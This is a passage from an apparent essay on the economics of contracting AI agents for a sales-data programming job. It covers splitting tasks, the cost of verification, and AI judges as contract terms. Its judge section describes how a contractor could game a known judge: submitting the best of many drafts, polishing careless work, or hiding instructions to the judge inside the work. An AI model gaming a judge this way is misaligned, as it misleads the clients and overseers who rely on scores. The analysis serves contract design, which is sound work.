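Some qualities belong to the whole program rather than to any one piece. Suppose the reading program must pass on every sale and may leave a missing date blank, while the date program must return only sales with valid dates. Both can meet their specifications, yet undated sales still disappear. A proof about the whole program could catch this error, but someone must still judge whether the four pieces form a design that another programmer can understand. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the related example of code that works but breaks something the client already had.

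Someone therefore has to be responsible for the complete program. Under Tomašev and colleagues' rules, a contractor that hires subcontractors remains accountable for everything it agreed to do, and must recover any loss from them. This gives it a reason to check how the pieces fit together, but only if the client can prove the result was bad.

Splitting a job also costs money, because each piece needs its own negotiation, contract and checks. Suppose a serious flaw costs the client 300, and an undivided job has a 20% chance of containing one. Dividing the job costs 30 and cuts the chance of a flaw within the pieces to 5%, but adds a 4% chance of a flaw between them. The expected loss falls from 60 to 27, a saving of 33, so the division just pays for itself. If the chance of a flaw between pieces were 6%, the saving would be only 27, less than the cost of dividing the job. Tomašev and colleagues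 accept that this overhead may not be worthwhile for short, routine jobs.

Checking more of the work does not necessarily end diversion either. If the client rewards four sets of tests instead of one and leaves maintainability unrewarded, the contractor has more reasons to move effort away from maintainability. Splitting helps most when it allows the important qualities to be checked, or when the unchecked work has a separate budget.

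#### The cost of checking

AI makes work cheaper to produce, but a person may still have to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe this as a race between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. They write the cost of verifying it as

w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's experience and t is the time before a mistake would show itself. Experience makes checking faster, but experienced people also charge more. If wages grow in proportion to S to the power 1.5, an expert with twice the experience takes half the time but costs 2.8 times as much an hour, so each check costs 41% more.

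A client should have the work checked only if the check costs less than the most the client would pay for safety. Suppose that the sales-data program costs 100 to produce and 40 to have a programmer review. If the production cost falls to 10, the review rises from 29% of the total cost to 80%. The review is as useful as before, but skipping it now saves a client comparing prices a much larger share of the total. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to skip such checks when somebody else will bear most of the harm.

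Their formula probably overstates the cost of slow feedback. It charges the expert's wage for the whole period in which a mistake might appear, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible throughout. A client could instead hold back 100 euros of the fee for three months, which would cost the contractor about 2 euros at 8% annual interest. This works for an undated sale that is discovered in March, provided the client can show that the contractor was at fault.

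Catalini and colleagues also recognise that some work, such as mathematical proofs, is easy to check. In the sales-data job, a program can confirm that no sale is missing, but only a skilled reader can judge the code's design. The client gains most by automating the easy checks and saving the reader's time for the rest.

### An AI judge as a contract term

A contract can also name an AI model to score the work, as the travel contract did for hotels. For the sales-data job, the client and contractor could agree on a model, a prompt and a list of criteria for readable code. The escrow program would then pay a bonus for a high score.

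Recent evidence suggests that strong models judge well when the criteria are clear. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate students and GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers into the same three categories and agreed on 90% to 93% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol rated more answers complete than the students did for each of the four tested models, by 1.4 percentage points on average. In *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert graded a sample of AI agents' responses to computer break-ins. Three AI judges scored within one point of the expert on 98% of the checkpoints. They were a little stricter than the expert and showed little favour to models from their own families.

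Other findings give less reason to trust LLM judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that some judges preferred their own writing or chose differently depending on which answer came first. In one study it cites, two small models gave highly repeatable scores that were only weakly related to those of a human panel, so a contract shouldn't treat repeatable scores as proof of accuracy. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites an experiment in which only the largest models agreed reasonably well with human exam graders, and even these tended to mark leniently.

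The choice of judge can also decide who ranks higher when scores are close. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) had four AI judges score the same 104 outputs. Three leading models averaged 4.31, 4.30 and 4.09, and their order depended on the judge. A bonus based on a small difference in scores would therefore reward luck as well as quality, so the parties should use a judge to separate clearly good work from clearly bad work.

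An imperfect judge can still provide a strong incentive. Suppose it approves 92% of careful work and only 8% of careless work. Taking care then raises the chance of a bonus by 84 percentage points. If care costs the contractor 10, a bonus of 12 is enough to make it worthwhile. But if the contractor can polish careless work so that it is approved 60% of the time, the bonus must be about 31. If polished but careless work is approved as often as careful work, no bonus will make care worthwhile.

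This is a serious weakness because the contractor knows the judge in advance. It can run the same model privately, write many versions and submit the one with the highest score. Suppose it writes 20 equally good versions, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring one will then score about 9 points too high on average. Recording only the first official score doesn't prevent this, since the contractor chooses the version before submitting it. A cruder method is to hide instructions to the judge inside the work, which Tomašev and colleagues list among the threats to verification.

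The agreement rates above were measured on answers that nobody had written to get a high score, so agreement may be lower when a judge's score decides a payment. Before signing, the parties should test the judge on careless work that another agent has polished to score well, and compare its scores with those of human reviewers.

The parties could also draw a judge at random from an agreed list after delivery. The contractor would then have to satisfy several models at once, though an honest contractor would risk drawing a harsh one. Alternatively, they could use a panel. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they always make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures how closely judges' errors coincide, as well as how accurate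 each judge is.

An AI judge is better suited to assessing maintainability than most other unverifiable terms, because the code contains much of what the judge needs. To assess care over unusual records, it would also need examples of those records. It is no better than an auditor at judging candour from a handover note.

### Matching the design to the job

| Design | Conditions under which it helps | Where it could help in the sales-data contract | Main way it fails |
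|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contractors | The tasks can be divided, and the contractor on a fixed fee works willingly | Searching for odd records, reviewing the code | One piece of work determines both speed and care |
| Ownership by the contractor's operator | The owner bears the cost of poor work and can tolerate the risk | Maintainability, choice of database | The harm falls on the client, or the client becomes too dependent |
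| Limits on competing activities | The activity takes effort or loyalty from the job, and a program can enforce the ban | Favouring the contractor's own products | The ban excludes a useful product or frees no resources |
| Random audits | An audit can distinguish careful work from careless work, and the penalty is large enough | Care over odd records | The contractor has too little to lose, or recognises the audit |
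| Announced checks | Penalties are too low for secret checks to deter neglect | The most important kinds of odd record | The contractor neglects everything else |
| Random weights | Both tasks are measurable, and the contractor dislikes risk | Balance between two sets of tests | A large operator ignores the risk |
| Contract-first decomposition | The important qualities survive division into checkable parts | Correct handling of each sale | Flaws arise between the parts, or the overhead is too high |
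| A fixed AI judge | The criteria are clear, the work contains the evidence, and polishing doesn't fool the judge | Maintainability | The contractor writes for the judge |
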